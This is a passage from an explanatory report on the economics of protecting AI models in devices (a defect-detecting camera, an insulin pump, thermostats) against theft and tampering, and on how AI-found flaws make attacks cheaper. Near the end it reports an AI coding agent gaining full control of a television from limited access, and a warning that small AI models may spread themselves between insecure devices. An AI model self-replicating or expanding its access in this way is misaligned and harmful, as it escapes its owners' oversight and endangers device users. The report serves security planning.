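The camera finds tiny cracks in metal parts. Its maker spent years collecting and labelling pictures of defects, and a competitor would gain $400,000 from a copy. Theft is profitable at level 2, where breaking the protection costs $50,000, but not at level 3, where it costs $500,000. The camera therefore needs level 3 for secrecy, which means the chip should resist simple glitch attacks and decrypt the weights only in protected memory that the thief can't easily read.

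A competitor could also buy a camera, show it thousands of parts and train an imitation on its outputs. If this produced an equally good model for $150,000, a stolen copy would be worth no more than that. The camera would still need level 3, but raising the cost of breaking into it above $150,000 would not reduce theft further, because the thief would switch to imitation.

The likely tamperer is a parts supplier who would gain $40,000 if ten cameras at one factory passed faulty parts. The attack costs $5,010 at level 1 and $50,200 at level 2, so level 2 is enough to protect integrity. With only ten cameras, nearly all the cost is in the first break, and unique keys add very little to it. If the parts were for car brakes, the harm would justify a higher level or regular checks by hand.

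#### A medical device with a published model

The pump uses a model to choose insulin doses from blood sugar readings. Because the maker has published the model so that doctors can check it, a copy is worth nothing to a thief. RAND notes that, in its own field, securing particular copies of a public model has no value. The pump's model needs no secrecy level, but the pump still has to protect its keys and the patient's records.

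A false dose could kill a patient, so a gang that could alter all 20,000 pumps might extort $10 million from the maker. The attack would cost $450,000 at level 2 and $20.5 million at level 3, so level 3 is enough to make it unprofitable.

But someone might want to kill one particular patient. If that were worth $1 million to the attacker, the attack would be profitable at level 3, where it costs $501,000, and only level 4 would make it too expensive. The maker could instead add a separate circuit that limits how much insulin the pump can deliver in an hour, whatever dose the model outputs. The Canadian guidance recommends such independent safety controls, including emergency stops and valves that spring back to a safe position. If the limit made a fatal dose impossible and cut the attacker's gain to $100,000, level 3 would be enough again.

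The pump also shouldn't stop when it detects an altered model, because the patient still needs insulin. IEC 62443 similarly prohibits security measures from interfering with essential functions in plants that must keep running, unless a risk assessment supports it. The pump could sound an alarm and switch to a low, fixed dose that a doctor has set in advance.

| Device | Level for the model's secrecy | Level for integrity |
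|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 2 |
| Factory camera | 3 | 2 |
| Insulin pump | None | 3 with an independent dose limit, 4 without |

These levels are only as reliable as the assumptions. If a copy of the camera's model were worth $600,000 instead of $400,000, the same method would give level 4 for secrecy.

### The case against more protection

Even when stealing a model would be profitable for a thief, preventing the theft may cost the maker more than it saves. Suppose better protection for the camera costs $150,000 in engineering and $20 for each of 2,000 units, or $190,000 in total. A theft would cost the maker $1.5 million in lost sales. If the protection lowers the chance of theft from 20 to 5 percent, it saves $225,000 on average, slightly more than it costs. If it lowers the chance from 10 to 5 percent, it saves only $75,000 on average and isn't worth buying.

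The case against stronger protection is much clearer for cheap products. A chip that costs one dollar more would add $500,000 to the cost of half a million thermostats, to protect a model that anyone can replace for $3,000. Masking a small sensor's calculations can also halve its battery life.

Strong protection also makes repair harder. A device that runs only software signed by its maker can't be fixed once the maker closes or stops supporting it. One compromise is to let the owner unlock an old device once the device has erased the key to its model. This would suit the camera but not the pump, because changed software could endanger the patient.

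Outsiders also need to examine devices. Researchers look for errors in the model, and lawyers may need evidence after an accident, as in the Key Largo crash. Secrecy makes both harder. A maker that publishes the model avoids part of this problem and can spend the money it would have spent on secrecy on integrity instead.

Companies that sell security have reasons to recommend more of it. PSA Certified (2024) surveyed 1,260 technology decision-makers in April 2024 and found that only half believed they were investing enough in security. The survey didn't compare their spending with their losses, so it can't show whether they were right.

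### Alternatives to hardware protection

Keeping the weights off a device is the surest way to stop someone copying them from it. The factory camera could find suspicious marks itself and send only pictures of those to a server, where a larger model checks whether the marks are cracks. The server can also limit each customer's queries to make the model harder to imitate. But inspection stops or gets worse whenever the connection fails. This approach doesn't suit an insulin pump, which can't depend on a network and whose model doesn't need to be secret.

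A watermark identifies a stolen copy but doesn't prevent theft or protect against tampering. It is useful only if the owner finds the copy and can act against the thief. A competitor who uses the model only inside its own factory may never be caught.

Contracts work best when the maker knows its customers. The camera's maker could rent the cameras to a few hundred factories, forbid them to extract the model and require them to return broken units. A thermostat maker can't realistically do this with half a million households. Once a model is online, its size affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes these measures more effective. A small model runs on almost any computer, so a takedown request achieves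 less.

Frequent updates make a stolen copy go out of date. If new versions cut the value of the camera's model from $400,000 to $40,000, theft would no longer be profitable at level 2, and the maker could use a cheaper chip. But a thief who has developed an attack can reuse it on each new version and pay only for repeating it. Updates therefore help most when repeating the attack is also expensive.

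The maker can also combine methods. For example, if the maker keeps the most valuable part of the model on a server, the part left on the device may be hardly worth stealing.

### Why a level ages

Both conditions depend on what an attack costs, and that changes while the device is in use. *How Embedded TCP/IP Stacks Breed Critical Vulnerabilities* (dos Santos, 2020) explains that attackers get a good return from flaws in devices' networking software because many makers use the same code, fixes reach products slowly or never, and the products stay in use for a long time.

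In 2026, AI systems made finding such flaws much cheaper. The security firm Forescout, where dos Santos works, used publicly available Claude models to examine ten pieces of networking software. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reported that Forescout found 99 flaws in 90 hours, work the firm estimated would have taken nine months without AI. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that 66 of them were previously unknown. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 to run, or at most about $35 for each new flaw.

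That price leaves out most of the human work. The automated analysis took about 10 hours, but people spent another 80 checking the results, and only 99 of 312 distinct candidates were real. Building the system took more time, and Forescout had already studied seven of the ten pieces of software. The comparison with nine months therefore overstates the AI's advantage, but the next search will be cheaper because the system is already built.

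Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. Some devices in Forescout's study no longer have a maker to fix their flaws.

Start-up software has the same problem. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in code that most hardware makers use for the first software a computer runs. Google's researchers used it to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot on. An attacker must reach the machine while it boots over a network and must know which version of the software it runs. The flaw mainly concerns servers, so it doesn't threaten a thermostat directly. But it had been in the code since 2008, and two companies' AI systems found it independently within about four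 months.

AI systems can also help exploit flaws. In April 2026, the security firm Calif gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex limited access to a Samsung television, and the agent gained full control of it (*$ cat bugs.txt*, 2026). Nozomi Networks' *Firmware Archaeology Toolset* (2026) describes an AI-assisted project that started with a device's encrypted firmware and found a way to take over the device remotely.

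The cost of repeating an attack may fall even faster. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports experiments in which cheap TV boxes ran capable AI models, and a warning that such models may soon spread by themselves between poorly secured devices. If a self-spreading model cut the cost of each repeat on the level 2 thermostats from $20 to $1, altering all of them would cost $550,000 and bring in $1.5 million.

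All this evidence concerns software, and none of it shows that AI has made glitching or reading a chip's emissions cheaper, although those attacks also involve a lot of searching and data analysis that AI could speed up. Makers can use the same AI tools to find flaws before a product goes on sale, but this helps new devices more than those already in people's homes.

If the cost of every attack halves every three years, it falls to about a tenth over ten years. Under the prices assumed for the first break, ageing over that period therefore lowers protection by one full level.

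After a year, the first break of the camera would cost about $397,000, slightly less than the original value of a copy of the model. But the model loses value as competitors catch up. If its value halves every two years, a copy would by then be worth only about $283,000, so theft would still not pay.

A false dose from the pump is just as dangerous in the pump's tenth year as in its first. At level 3, the $10 million ransom attack would become profitable after little more than three years, while at level 4 it would still cost about $40 million after ten. A pump that has to last ten years should therefore start at level 4, even with the dose limit, or its maker should plan to replace the parts that updates can't fix.
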